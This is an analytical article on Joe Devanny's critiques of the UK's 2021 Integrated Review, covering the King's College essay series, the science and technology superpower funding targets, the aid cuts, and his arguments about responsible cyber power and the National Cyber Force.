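# Joe Devanny on the Integrated Review and Britain's science and technology ambitions

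## Who Joe Devanny is and what the 2021 Review promised

Joe Devanny is a senior lecturer in national security studies at King's College London. Much of his work since 2021 concerns the Integrated Review, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), the UK strategy for security, defence, development and foreign policy that Boris Johnson's government published that March. His main judgement, reached with his King's colleague John Gearson, is that ministers had identified the right challenges but had not matched them with enough resources, and had exaggerated their break with earlier governments. In the second volume of *The Integrated Review In Context*, Devanny and Gearson (2021) called the impression this created "unrealistic" and "false", and described that view as a common thread in the essays they had edited. Their judgement can be tested against events because the government attached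 dates and sums of money to many of its ambitions.

### Career

Devanny holds a Cambridge doctorate in political theory. According to his King's College London staff profile, *Joseph Devanny*, he worked for the British government and then briefly in academic publishing before turning to research on how Whitehall runs itself. His postdoctoral work at the Institute for Government, a London think tank, and the Policy Institute at King's was part of a project on the contemporary history of Whitehall. He was later a research fellow at the International Centre for Security Analysis at King's and programme director for security at the firm Ridgeway Information. He then joined the Department of War Studies at King's, where he is deputy director of the Centre for Defence Studies, a research and consultancy centre that Gearson directs.

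Devanny wrote about the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that coordinates national security policy, well before the Integrated Review. In November 2014 he and Josh Harris published *The National Security Council*, an Institute for Government report that discusses the committee, then four years old, in the context of a century of earlier efforts at coordination. In *Co-ordinating UK Foreign and Security Policy*, Devanny (2015) closely linked the council's success to the prime minister's investment in it. When Theresa May took office, Devanny (2016), in *Could Theresa May's appointment prompt a rethink*, thought it would be unsurprising if she brought no immediate blueprint for reform. She had spent the previous six years in one of the government's most demanding jobs, whereas David Cameron had spent five years in opposition preparing his blueprint.

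He has also worked inside the department responsible for much of the policy he studies. In June 2022 the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, announced three fellowships at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Devanny's, worth £93,594.67 according to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme*, covered "law, values and ethics in the international digital and telecommunications environment". Such awards are meant to embed researchers in the department and have them contribute to its policy work, according to the British Academy's *Three outstanding researchers awarded Innovation Fellowships to work with FCDO* (2022). His fellowship ran through 2022 and 2023, so it overlapped with the writing of the Refresh, the update of the Integrated Review that Rishi Sunak's government published in March 2023. Neither the announcement nor the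 award record connects him with drafting it.

Devanny's profile lists two research interests, national security strategy and cyber statecraft. He has written at length about cyber but only briefly about AI, so his view of the government's AI ambitions comes mostly from his writing on its strategy as a whole.

### The King's essay series

The essay series that Devanny co-edited, "The Integrated Review in Context", began as a plan for a discussion event. The organisers had too many topics and speakers, so they commissioned essays, and then had too many essays for one volume. The Centre for Defence Studies published three volumes. *A Strategy Fit for the 2020s?* (July 2021) has twenty essays, mainly on foreign policy. *Defence and Security in Focus* (October 2021) has nineteen. *One Year On* (October 2022) has ten, and Hillary Briffa, a lecturer in national security studies at King's, joined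 Devanny and Gearson in editing it. They had planned to publish it on the Review's first anniversary, in March 2022, but it appeared as a volume eighteen months after the Review, as Liz Truss was replacing Johnson.

Devanny wrote one of these 49 essays alone, a short piece on cyber power in the second volume. He co-wrote two more in the first volume, one with Philip Berry on international development and one with Vinicius de Carvalho on how the Review looked from Brazil. He and his fellow editors also wrote the introduction to each volume. Other people wrote the remaining 46 essays, including all five in the second volume's section on science, technology and industry.

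The distinction matters because the contributors disagree. They range from doctoral students to former ministers, two former National Security Advisers and a former chief of the Secret Intelligence Service. For example, the Conservative MP Julian Lewis argued in the second volume that raising the ceiling on Britain's nuclear warheads was consistent with the country's treaty obligations, while Grant Christopher and Alberto Muti, of the verification organisation VERTIC, saw a tension between the two. Devanny and Gearson (2021), in the first volume of *The Integrated Review In Context*, presented the essays as provisional snapshots and suggested that readers return to them over the next five to ten years to see how expert opinion had shifted.

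### How Britain makes a national security strategy

A national security strategy is a government's public statement of the interests it means to protect, the threats to them, its goals and, at least in outline, how it plans to achieve them. In his essay for the first King's volume, Peter Ricketts, Britain's first National Security Adviser, borrowed a shorter definition from the Yale historian John Lewis Gaddis, who describes strategy as aligning "potentially unlimited aspirations with necessarily limited capabilities".

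Britain had no regular cycle of such documents before 2010. The Labour government held a Strategic Defence Review in 1998 and added a chapter to it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the next full review did not come until 2010. In between, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and the campaign against terrorism absorbed most of the attention. Devanny and Gearson (2021) describe in *The Integrated Review in Context* what changed after the 2010 election. Cameron asked Ricketts, then the most senior official at the Foreign Office, to lead a reform. Ricketts became National Security Adviser and set up the National Security Council with a supporting secretariat in the Cabinet Office. The British reformers copied the post, the council and the practice of regular strategic reviews from the United States, which had long had all three. From then on the government was to publish a National Security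 Strategy and a Strategic Defence and Security Review every five years, matching the fixed-term parliaments it legislated for in 2011.

Officials based the 2010 strategy on a risk assessment. They scored each risk by likelihood and impact, then sorted the risks into three tiers. Ricketts recalls four risks in the top tier: terrorism, an international military intervention, major cyber attacks, and natural hazards such as floods and pandemics.

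The review cycle has been flexible: after the 2015 review, May's government carried out an extra one in 2018, between the scheduled dates. Prime ministers have also altered the national security machinery. May let Mark Sedwill serve as National Security Adviser and Cabinet Secretary at the same time. Johnson first chose his Brexit negotiator, David Frost, to succeed Sedwill as National Security Adviser, then gave the post to Stephen Lovegrove, who had run the Ministry of Defence. Truss appointed a diplomat, Tim Barrow, and renamed the National Security Council the Foreign Policy and Security Council.

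Johnson announced the Integrated Review on 26 February 2020 and promised to go beyond "the parameters of a traditional review", as Hew Strachan recounts in *Global Britain in a competitive age*. The pandemic delayed publication until 16 March 2021. Johnson's government called the review the biggest of its kind since the end of the Cold War.

A strategy on this scale leaves most of the detail to sub-strategies, narrower documents in which departments turn its aims into policy. Briffa, Devanny and Gearson (2022), in the third volume of *The Integrated Review In Context*, write that sub-strategies supply the detail "necessarily absent from the top-level vision". Under the 2010 arrangements, for example, the government published a National Cyber Security Strategy every five years. In 2021 the UK government issued a Defence Command Paper alongside the Integrated Review and undertook to publish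 further strategies on cyber, resilience, space, international development and the defence industry. The Treasury allocates money separately, in spending reviews. The spending review that paid for the Integrated Review's first measures dated from November 2020, four months before the strategy appeared. Ministers expected later spending reviews to follow the strategy's priorities.

### The four objectives

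The Integrated Review looks ahead over two periods. It opens with the prime minister's vision for 2030 and then sets out a "Strategic Framework" of objectives and priority actions to 2025. The UK government gave the framework four objectives:

- sustaining strategic advantage through science and technology;
- shaping the open international order of the future, including the rules for cyberspace, space, data and emerging technologies (those, such as AI and quantum computing, that governments expect to affect national power);
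- strengthening security and defence at home and overseas, with NATO as the foundation and Russia as the most acute threat;
- building resilience at home and overseas, against hazards that run from cyber attacks to pandemics and climate change.

Science and technology came first, and ministers described it as an essential foundation for the other three. They argued that the ability to develop and exploit technology would become an increasingly important measure of a country's power, bringing economic, political and military advantages, and that competition for it was growing among states and large companies. They also said that British researchers and inventors could find support for early-stage work but often lost it before a product reached the market, and that the ideas and the companies sometimes moved abroad.

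### The superpower goal and the money

Johnson's foreword set the aim of securing Britain's status as a "Science and Tech Superpower" by 2030. In the vision that follows, that status means still ranking "at least third in the world" on the relevant measures of research and innovation, and having gained a lead in critical areas, with AI the only example named. The UK government did not specify the measures, but the rankings it cited elsewhere in the document included fourth place in the Global Innovation Index, third for technology companies worth more than a billion dollars, and second for Nobel prizes.

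A letter of advice on the government's website, the UK government's *The UK as a science and technology superpower*, attaches numbers to the same 2030 goal. Its signatories wanted investment in science, engineering and technology to rise by at least 50%, and the share of it that comes from business and industry to rise from 55% to 75%. Neither figure is in the Integrated Review, whose main financial commitments to research were these:

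| Commitment | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development across the whole economy | 2.4% of GDP | by 2027 |
| Research funding through the business department | nearly £15 billion | 2020 Spending Review |
| Core research budgets of UK Research and Innovation and the National Academies | growth averaging more than £400 million a year | three years |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | at least £800 million | not stated |
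| Defence research and development | at least £6.6 billion | four years |
| Additional research and development for the security and intelligence agencies | £695 million | 2021–22 to 2024–25 |

The 2.4% target covers spending by companies and foreign investors as well as by the state. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency was to be an independent body that would fund high-risk, potentially high-reward research. The defence money was part of a cash increase of more than £24 billion in the military budget over four years, and ministers earmarked it for fields including space, directed energy weapons, high-speed missiles and AI.

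Besides funding, ministers promised to move research from laboratory to market faster, protect sensitive research and intellectual property, build scientific partnerships abroad and attract foreign researchers with a Global Talent Visa. They also wanted new teams within government to look for important technologies and assess which deserved priority.

### Own, collaborate, access

The UK government introduced a framework called "own-collaborate-access" for choosing among technologies. To *own* a technology meant that Britain would lead its development from discovery to large-scale manufacture and sale. To *collaborate* on one meant contributing something distinctive to work shared with others. To *access* one meant acquiring it from elsewhere through deals, options and relationships. The categories overlap, since even an owned technology would always involve some collaboration and access.

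To choose priority fields, officials would look first for technologies with the greatest social and economic benefit, or those that could help with the most pressing global problems. They would then look for fields in which Britain could lead, or in which relying on suppliers outside its alliances would carry unacceptable risk. The state would mainly enable companies and researchers. In the "own" category it might offer better funding, regulation and incentives; in "collaborate" it would find partners and create the right market conditions; in "access" it might run schemes for investing in technology companies.

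### AI beside quantum, engineering biology and cyber

The framework comes with three case studies: quantum computing, engineering biology (designing and redesigning biological systems on engineering principles) and AI. The UK government did not assign any of them to "own", "collaborate" or "access". It judged Britain well placed to become a global leader in quantum computing and offered grants, prototype contracts and training through a National Quantum Computing Centre and a wider national programme. It considered Britain strong in engineering biology but slow to commercialise it, and promised help with developing and manufacturing products at scale.

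In the one-paragraph case study on AI, ministers claimed an "early lead" and credited British research, a healthy start-up scene and the country's history in computing. They pointed to a partnership between government, industry and universities worth nearly £1 billion, the only sum of money in any of the three case studies. It was meant to train and recruit specialists, increase investment in research, support the effective and ethical adoption of AI, and find foreign partners for research, ethics and regulation. Ministers also said that investment was growing in military and security uses such as autonomy, logistics and intelligence, and that they were reviewing the country's AI needs for the next decade. Elsewhere in the document, AI comes up mostly in passing, as in a reference to the ethical framework that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had published in February 2021 for its own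 use of the technology.

Cyber received far more space. Ministers made it the second of the science and technology objective's two goals, under the heading of "responsible, democratic cyber power". They formally defined it, set five priority actions, separately described the new National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, and promised a full strategy before the end of 2021. They listed microprocessors, secure systems design, quantum technologies and new forms of data transmission as examples of technologies vital to cyber power, but did not list AI.

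## 2021: was the Review coherent and could it be delivered?

Devanny and Gearson made four main criticisms of the Integrated Review in their introductions to the July and October volumes of the King's essay series. They thought it was less original than Johnson claimed and too ambitious for its funding. They also thought ministers had avoided ranking their priorities, and that other government policies were working against the strategy. Both introductions contain few figures, so most of the evidence for and against these criticisms comes from the volumes' contributors, a parliamentary committee and the government.

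### How new was it?

Johnson had called his review the biggest since the end of the Cold War. Devanny and Gearson answered that governments had spent two decades trying to make departments work together on security, whether or not they called their reviews "integrated". Officials who once spoke of "defence and overseas policy" now spoke of "national security", which also covered domestic threats. The two also observed that most governments complain about the coordination they inherit. Johnson's party had held office for over a decade, so his complaints were about fellow Conservatives, and Devanny and Gearson read much of the Review as criticism of Cameron and May.

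Ministers partly agreed, admitting in the chapter on implementation that integration was "not a new theme" and pointing to existing joint units, funds and committees. The 2010 review had already gone beyond defence to cover foreign policy, development, domestic security and resilience. In 2018 May's government added a "Fusion Doctrine" meant to deepen joint working across departments. Hugo Rosemont noted in the October volume that it was also meant to treat industry as a core part of national security and no longer just a supplier of equipment. Johnson's ministers largely dropped the word "fusion". In September 2021 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers, reported that it could find little qualitative difference between the old "fusion" and the new "integration".

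Pauline Neville-Jones, a security minister under Cameron, took the other side. In her essay for Devanny and Gearson's July volume, she called the Review a "different kettle of fish". Earlier strategies had assumed the British economy would carry on much as before, whereas this one assumed Britain would become a science and technology superpower by 2030, so success abroad would depend on industrial policy at home. John Sawers, a former chief of the Secret Intelligence Service, was also struck that ministers no longer thought it enough to defend the post-Cold War international order.

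These points concern the content of the strategy, whereas Devanny and Gearson were writing mainly about the effort to join up government. They were right about that effort, as ministers had conceded. Neville-Jones does show that something had changed, but her point also makes the question of delivery more pressing, because if foreign policy depends on transforming industry, failures in research or manufacturing are also failures of foreign policy.

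### "False" and "unrealistic"

Devanny and Gearson called the impression the Review gave "false" because earlier governments had understood the same challenges in much the same way. Good evidence supports this. In 2010, officials had put major cyber attacks and pandemics in the top tier of risks. Mark Lyall Grant, National Security Adviser from 2015 to 2017, recalled in the July volume that the 2015 review had named the erosion of the rules-based international order as one of the most serious threats to Britain.

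Defence industrial policy is a more mixed case. Peter Watkins, a former director general at the Ministry of Defence, compared the Defence and Security Industrial Strategy, which ministers published a week after the Review, with a 2012 white paper. He found some of the same promises in both, including reform of the contracting rules and help for small firms. He also found two real changes. Ministers now called the defence industry a "strategic capability", and they dropped the ministry's long-standing preference for global competition by default. Watkins welcomed both changes as overdue but doubted that officials would quickly shed their old habits.

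The government had seen the danger of a pandemic in 2010, yet it coped badly when one came in 2020. Devanny and Gearson asked whether the fault lay in strategy or in implementation, but did not answer the question. The Joint Committee gave part of the answer. It said ministers had abandoned the National Security Council's structures and improvised when covid-19 came, which it called a serious mistake. A new strategy would not by itself prevent this from happening again.

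The editors thought the impression was "unrealistic" because resources did not appear to match the size of the task, but they offered no costing. Their charge was open to dispute for defence in 2021, because ministers had just promised the armed forces a large four-year budget increase. Malcolm Rifkind, who had worked with a shrinking budget as Defence Secretary in the 1990s, judged the Review "fit for purpose" and welcomed the increase. Watkins called the increase an agreeable surprise, but asked how long it would last once equipment costs began to grow.

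Ministers planned to cut the regular army from 82,000 to 72,500 while promising a more active global role. Lyall Grant defended the cut, writing that the ministry had never managed to recruit 82,000 soldiers and that this was the only one of the 2015 review's 89 commitments consistently off track. He added that modern operations called for more special forces and drones and less infantry. Yet he thought a credible "Global Britain" would need to keep more troops deployed overseas at once than Britain then could. In the October volume, Andrew Curtis, a retired Royal Air Force officer, complained that the government had published too little about its planning assumptions for outsiders to tell what it expected to get for its money. The historian Hew Strachan, writing separately from the King's project, concluded that the planned capabilities fell short of the task.

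Defence and the core research budgets had settlements lasting several years, but many departments did not. The Joint Committee thought the lack of money attached to most departments' commitments undermined the credibility of the whole Review. It was fair to call the diplomatic and development agenda "unrealistic" because it had no budget, but applying the word to defence and research, which had funding, was a prediction that they would fall short.

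### Priorities and the next spending review

Devanny and Gearson's third criticism was that ministers had been reluctant to decide which challenges to tackle first and which to fund properly. They argued that the strategy therefore risked being overtaken by the spending review that always seems to follow such announcements.

Ricketts was blunter, writing in the July volume that good strategy comes down to choices and "I do not find any in the Integrated Review". He had in mind 2010, when his team faced a £38 billion gap between the defence programme and the defence budget. But the team sorted risks into tiers, and the government published its strategy on the same day as its spending plans, so that the top risks received extra money. In 2021 ministers muddled the order, settling the rise in defence spending and the cut in aid before the strategy appeared and leaving most other budgets until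 that autumn.

The Joint Committee found the same weakness in the machinery of government. It reported that final allocations were often the product of "a battle of wills" between individual ministers, Number 10 and the Treasury. The government had also removed the tiers from its 2019 risk assessment without telling Parliament, and the committee could not tell how the government now ranked the risks. The committee wanted future strategies and multi-year spending reviews to run in parallel, though it accepted that the pandemic had prevented this in 2021.

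Ricketts overstated his case a little. Johnson had named climate change and biodiversity loss as his government's first international priority. Rifkind pointed out that ministers also treated Russia as a more immediate threat than China, the reverse of the Biden administration's order. For technology, ministers at least had a method of choosing, the own-collaborate-access framework. But they had not given anything up. Neville-Jones, who admired the Review, noticed that they had kept every existing security obligation in the Euro-Atlantic area and added a tilt to the Indo-Pacific, a central role on climate change, and the championing of free trade, human rights and biodiversity. She presumed that the priorities would emerge from bargaining between ministers in the next spending round, which is close to what Devanny and Gearson feared.

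### Brexit, the Union and the prime minister's time

The fourth criticism concerned decisions outside the strategy. Devanny and Gearson called Johnson's domestic policies the Review's "elephants in the room". They argued that a cohesive and productive country is harder for hostile states to subvert and better able to pay for its defence. Five years of argument over Brexit had strained relations between the nations of the United Kingdom and with its European neighbours, and had made Britain a less useful partner to Washington in some respects.

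Devanny and Gearson used AUKUS as an example. In September 2021 Australia abandoned a contract for French submarines in favour of nuclear-powered ones developed with Britain and the United States. The three governments appeared not to have considered how to soften the French reaction. Devanny and Gearson saw this as part of a wider reluctance under Johnson to admit that Britain needed its European allies. Sawers and Rifkind, who both viewed the Review favourably, also thought its treatment of Europe was thin.

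Lyall Grant disagreed about Brexit itself. He argued that British security rests on the country's own forces and intelligence agencies, on NATO and on bilateral alliances, none of which depended on membership of the European Union, and that British influence rests on assets that existed before the country joined in 1973. But he accepted that "Global Britain" would suffer if Brexit led to economic decline or the break-up of the United Kingdom, and he thought Scottish independence would do more harm to Britain's standing than Brexit ever could. His view of the Union was close to the editors'. The Joint Committee added that ministers had sidelined the devolved governments in national security decisions, even though the Review said so much about the Union.

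Johnson's own attention was another concern. Stephen Lovegrove, his National Security Adviser, had reorganised the National Security Council so that the prime minister would chair only half of its meetings, while a second group of ministers would meet without a permanent chair. Devanny and Gearson, citing the Joint Committee, reported that Johnson would routinely spend roughly 65% of the time his predecessors had spent in such meetings. They misread the committee's report, which says the time would fall by 65% compared with the earlier practice of weekly meetings while Parliament was sitting, leaving about 35% of the former time.

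The correct figure supports their argument. They had been cautious about it, allowing that fewer meetings might be right for this premiership, and hours in a committee are a crude measure of a prime minister's control. The committee of MPs and peers was more critical and saw a "more casual approach to national security". A government spokesman replied that the machinery was being strengthened, according to the BBC's *UK security planning loose and lacks oversight, MPs and peers say*. But in December the committee wrote to Johnson that it was "profoundly concerned", in a letter headed *Safeguarding the UK's National Security* (2021).

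### The aid budget

Devanny made the charge of incoherence most fully in *The Review and International Development*, an essay on aid written with Philip Berry, a colleague at King's (Devanny and Berry, 2021). They argue that the order of events matters. Johnson announced in June 2020 that he would merge the Department for International Development into the Foreign Office, and the combined department opened that September, six months before the Review. Rishi Sunak, as Chancellor, then cut aid from 0.7% of national income, a level fixed in law since 2015, to 0.5%. The cut saved an estimated £4 billion, about as much as the annual increase in defence spending.

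By the time ministers published a strategy for integrating development with defence and diplomacy, they had already decided which department would run development and how much money it would get. Devanny and Berry also thought the timing poor, since the merger made two large departments focus on reorganising themselves in the first months of a pandemic. These decisions also weakened the soft power the strategy relied on, meaning the ability to influence others by attraction and example. Ministers wanted Britain to be a "soft power superpower", yet it was the only G7 member cutting aid in the year it chaired the group.

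They conceded that at 0.5% the British aid budget was still large by international standards, and that with the pandemic having opened a huge deficit, it was reasonable for Sunak to look for savings. They also accepted that polls suggested broad public support for the cut. But they did not believe that the deficit explained the cut. Citing the Institute for Fiscal Studies, they compared the £4 billion cut with £250 billion of extra pandemic support in 2020–21 and another £94 billion the year after. They concluded that the cut was a political act, which ended some fifteen years of agreement between the parties.

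Johnson defended the merger by saying that Britain had to speak abroad with one voice, and the government presented the new department as integration in practice. It promised to return aid spending to 0.7% of national income when the public finances allowed. Lyall Grant thought a merger was inevitable. As an ambassador, he had found the old development department too much like a giant charity, and he had never wanted the 0.7% target in law. He doubted that the merger or the aid cut would do serious harm, but he warned that some bilateral programmes faced cuts of up to 80% because Britain had made long-term promises to multilateral bodies. Sawers thought the aid cut was reasonable and that the real damage was the loss of the old department's expertise.

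A merger integrates two departments, so calling this one incoherent needs some justification. Devanny and Berry replied that a cabinet and National Security Council full of critics of the old department could have changed its direction without abolishing it. That is plausible, and the order of events is firm evidence that the Review did not guide the decision. Their claim about lost influence is weaker because they gave reasons to expect the loss but did not measure it.

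Devanny and Berry also thought the next Labour manifesto would probably pledge to undo the merger. Since 1964, Labour governments had tended to make development an independent department and Conservative ones to return it to the Foreign Office. Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, had kept a separate shadow minister for it.

### The same test for science and technology

Devanny and Gearson themselves wrote much less about the superpower goal. They made it the subject of the October volume's closing section because ministers had emphasised it so heavily, and their general verdict, that the ambition was sound but the resources doubtful, applies to it too. But they did not examine the research targets one by one, and neither introduction discusses AI. Their contributors made the detailed criticisms.

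Valtteri Vuorisalo, a visiting fellow at King's, found the Review inspiring but asked whether it was too ambitious. He wrote that ministers wanted Britain to be a "data hub" but had not explained which data mattered, who would be in charge, or what would happen to the old systems that government still ran on. He thought this omission was especially serious for AI, because AI depends on data and China can collect it with fewer legal and ethical limits. Slow procurement made the problem worse, because by the time a democratic government takes delivery of a technology, better ones are often on the market.

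Rosemont found that government and companies had many points of contact, but nobody at the centre coordinated them. He proposed a single strategy for working with the private sector on security, overseen by a senior Cabinet Office official whose role would be modelled on that of the American deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology.

Christopher Kinsey and Ron Ti were concerned about the small and medium-sized firms that make up 95% of the security market. They found no specific measures to help these firms enter the market, and nothing to connect inventors with the seed capital they would need to sell their inventions. Existing schemes were bureaucratic and often too small. They warned that without more detail, the sector would get little more than "statements of intent".

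Peter Rochelle, a retired air vice-marshal who had become chief operating officer of the quantum encryption company Arqit, blamed Whitehall's fear of risk. His best example was graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon that researchers had isolated in Britain. By the time the country had a national institute to exploit it, eleven years later, there were more than 1,000 related patents in the United States and 4,000 in China. He feared the same for quantum computing, where four physicists from British universities had taken their company to Silicon Valley for £215 million of venture capital. Rochelle had a commercial interest in quantum spending, but he did more than ask for money. He praised the extra £1.4 billion a year for core research and worried that ministers would spread it too thinly. He also cited the Tempest combat aircraft, on which he had worked, as proof that government, industry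 and the armed forces could move quickly when they agreed on an aim.

Neville-Jones had a similar worry, though she was more sympathetic. She pointed out that the 2.4% target for research spending was only the European average at the time, and that meeting it in 2027 would leave just three years to become a superpower. More than half the money would have to come from companies, whose investment had been weak. She feared "watering can" investment, spread over so many fields that none would get enough to build a leading industry. She and Rifkind both thought the ambition itself was right. Rifkind was pleased that ministers were no longer complacent about Britain's Nobel prizes and had admitted that foreign firms too often turned British discoveries into products.

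Hardly anyone in the King's volumes, critic or defender, disputed that technology deserved its place in the strategy. They disagreed about how much confidence to place in a plan without details. It did not help that Johnson's government, early on, left the Business Secretary, whose department funded most of the research programme, off the National Security Council when it revised the membership. The Joint Committee called this a serious omission and asked for the post to be restored.

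Ministers could still say that the sub-strategies would supply the details. Alexi Drew, a technology researcher at King's who did not contribute to the edited volumes, had followed the cross-references through some 300 pages of the Review and its companion documents. Drew (2021) reported in *The Integrated Review* that each document tended to refer readers to another for the specifics, which were missing. Ministers acknowledged a shortage of technical skills, for example, without explaining how they would train or keep the people they needed. Drew still had hope for the papers to come, beginning with the cyber strategy due later that year.

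## 2021: cyber power as the detailed case

Devanny published *The Review and Responsible, Democratic Cyber Power* in October, while ministers were still preparing the cyber strategy that Drew was waiting for. Devanny (2021) asked what the government meant by "responsible, democratic cyber power" and whether it was organised to live up to that phrase. He did not discuss AI. He had worked out much of the argument over the previous year, first alone and then with colleagues, and those earlier pieces explain steps that he covered only briefly in the October essay.

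### A broad definition and its opposites

Ministers defined cyber power as "the ability to protect and promote national interests in and through cyberspace". They listed three parts: gaining the benefits of cyberspace for citizens and the economy, working with partners towards a cyberspace that reflects British values, and using cyber capabilities to influence events in the real world. Devanny called this definition very broad. It covers both advice on passwords and attacks on a terrorist group's communications, so it gives officials little help in choosing between them. He also pointed out what ministers had only implied, that if cyber power means pursuing national interests in a domain all countries share, some states will refuse to help shape it to British values, and some will object to British operations.

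Devanny thought it easiest, although imprecise, to define "responsible, democratic" conduct by its opposites. He derived some clear prohibitions from the long and growing list of activities by Russia, China, North Korea and others that Britain had publicly condemned. A responsible, democratic state should not harbour cybercriminals, engage in cybercrime itself, or attack critical civilian infrastructure to coerce or punish another government. Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, had promoted the idea of cyber power since 2019. Devanny's method suits the history of the phrase because, according to Andrew Dwyer in RUSI's *Reflecting on Cyber Power*, the adjectives were meant to set Britain apart from states such as Iran, North Korea and Russia.

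Devanny found that the method fails for two kinds of activity. The first is the supply chain attack, in which spies compromise a product or supplier that their targets rely on, instead of breaking into each target separately. American politicians and commentators were then debating how to punish Russia for one such operation, the SolarWinds breach of 2020. Devanny thought they had forgotten Edward Snowden's leaks of 2013, which exposed large-scale spying by the United States and its allies. If democracies also conduct such operations, condemning them does not show what a responsible state would do. The second is holding offensive capabilities against another country's infrastructure as a last resort, in case deterrence fails. Britain condemns attacks of this kind but may still want to be able to carry them out.

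He left both questions open in October, although he had gone further on infrastructure the previous December in *The Ethics of Offensive Cyber* (Devanny, 2020). There he pointed out that a deterrent threat works only if the adversary believes it, so a government that threatens a power grid must be willing to attack one. He asked whether Britain should refuse to carry out operations that would endanger everyone if every capable state did the same. He preferred to target adversaries' military and cyber infrastructure, but conceded that deterrent operations might still become an important part of British practice. In *What Will Britain's New Cyber Force Actually Do?*, Devanny and Stevens (2021) wanted governments to put hospitals off limits entirely.

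Devanny, Martin and Stevens treat political spying as normal business between states in *On the strategic consequences of digital espionage* (2021). They expect governments that discover they have been spied on to respond proportionately in most cases, though domestic politics pushes them towards harsher measures. This is realistic, but it concedes that being "responsible" cannot mean giving up espionage.

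Ministers answered some of this by saying that British operations were targeted and proportionate, and complied with international law and two British statutes, the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?*, a King's report published in April 2021, Devanny, Dwyer and colleagues replied that ministers had explained when Britain could use offensive capabilities but had said much less about when it should. They also noted that the government had earlier promised "legal, ethical and proportionate" operations, but that the Review omitted the language of ethical cyber operations. The criticism is fair, because a legal test rules out some operations but ministers still have to choose among the lawful ones. Two years later, in *From Cyber Security to Cyber Power*, Devanny and Dwyer (2023) still found several possible interpretations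 of the concept and even more ways to implement it.

### Security, power and the debt to Ciaran Martin

Britain's earlier strategies, from 2009, 2011 and 2016, were all cyber *security* strategies. Ministers now promised a "whole-of-cyber" approach that would also cover offence. Devanny found the wording cryptic. He thought looking at the whole system was the only sensible way to proceed, but he did not assume that its parts would help one another.

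Offensive operations and espionage often depend on flaws in software that many people use. Officials who discover such a flaw can disclose it, so that the manufacturer repairs it for everyone, or keep it secret and exploit it. Britain decides through a formal procedure called the vulnerabilities equities process, which began as an argument between spies and defenders. Devanny and Stevens feared that a growing National Cyber Force would add a third party to that argument, on the side of secrecy. They also worried that, in the worst case, the force would be the "bright, shiny new thing" that got first pick of the best staff and left cyber security weaker.

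Much of this comes from Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of GCHQ. He made his case for restraint in a lecture at King's that November, *Cyber weapons are called viruses for a reason* (Martin, 2020). He said that Western societies depend too heavily on the internet ever to gain from an insecure one, according to BBC News' *'Don't weaponise the net' warns former NCSC cyber-chief Ciaran Martin*. He also warned that governments cannot count on keeping their cyber tools secret. North Korean hackers had repurposed a stolen American one for the 2017 WannaCry attack, which hit the National Health Service.

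Martin sorted cyber operations into five levels of severity. A month later Devanny condensed them into three: skirmishing with hostile hackers, standalone strategic operations, and operations that support the armed forces in a war. He found the first and last easiest to justify. In the October essay he credited Martin with showing that there is "nothing inevitable about achieving virtuous synergy" between cyber security and cyber power.

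Two days after the Review appeared, Martin wrote in Prospect's *Why the government's integrated defence review risks sounding like "cyber-rattling"* (2021) that he saw no overarching reason to put security and offence in one strategy, except that both need people skilled with computers. Devanny, by contrast, accepted the single strategy and wanted someone to manage the balance. Both put security first, but they were close collaborators and Martin wrote the foreword to the April report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

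### What could 3,000 people do?

Devanny's main example is the National Cyber Force, which ministers planned to expand over the decade from a few hundred people to 3,000. Devanny and colleagues recount that in 2018 the government pledged £250 million and planned to grow the Force from 500 to 2,000. Johnson announced the higher target in November 2020.

The Force's remit covers countering hostile activity in cyberspace, supporting military operations, and pursuing criminals and terrorists. Devanny considered each an important national priority but did not believe that even 3,000 people could do all of them equally well. He compared the publicity about the Force to a restaurant menu with a very wide range of dishes, and thought the Force's success would depend on how well the government narrowed it to a set menu.

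The earlier pieces give the reasons. At full strength the Force would still be about half the size US Cyber Command had already reached in 2021. It would also compete for scarce specialists with its parent organisations and private companies. And headcount is a poor guide to ability, because the government could hire a smaller number of highly skilled operators and developers or expand quickly with less skilled ones.

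In the April report, Devanny and his co-authors also proposed priorities for the Force. They wanted most operations to be persistent, low-level action against the cyber infrastructure of hostile states and criminal groups, alongside support for the armed forces. They advised against concentrating on adversaries' critical infrastructure. These are real priorities, but they leave the Force with most of its original missions, and the report does not specify how many people each mission should get.

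The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, took a more favourable view of the same organisation. In *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, its analysts found nothing comparable in any other country. They argued that a single force suits Britain, which has fewer people and less money than the United States or China, because it lets the country move skills to wherever they are most needed. This partly answers Devanny's concern, since one commander can redirect a small pool of specialists more easily than several agencies can.

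Yet the commander reports to the heads of both GCHQ and Strategic Command, and either the Foreign Secretary or the Defence Secretary authorises operations, depending on the mission. When they disagree, someone above them has to decide. Devanny and his co-authors had reason to raise this, because GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence had a history of disputes over authority for particular operations. The institute showed that the Force could set priorities, but Devanny was asking who would make it set them. The public record does not settle the matter. In 2023 the National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* still described a broad remit, but a secret organisation may well have priorities it does not publish.

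### Ownership, skills and resilience

Devanny wanted clearer and simpler "ownership" of cyber among ministers and officials. In April he and his co-authors had proposed a deputy national security adviser for cyber, like the post the White House had created that January. Several deputy advisers had handled cyber along with other subjects, but none had worked only on cyber. They also suggested giving some ministers cyber portfolios spanning two or more departments. In a summary of the report, Devanny and Dwyer wrote that the centre of government should be "an active manager and honest broker".

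By October the government had made no such changes, either in the Review or in the new National Security Adviser's internal review that followed. Devanny called this a missed opportunity. His description of the structures as unrevised is a little too sweeping, because the Review had announced that a small group of ministers would coordinate decisions on cyber. Devanny knew about this group. In December 2020 he had called for the revival of the National Security Council's cyber sub-committee, which appears not to have met after Johnson took office, and the April report welcomed the new group as a reversal, though it also had to ask who belonged to the group and what it was for. It would be fairer to say that ministers had restored some coordination at the top but left responsibilities below it unchanged.

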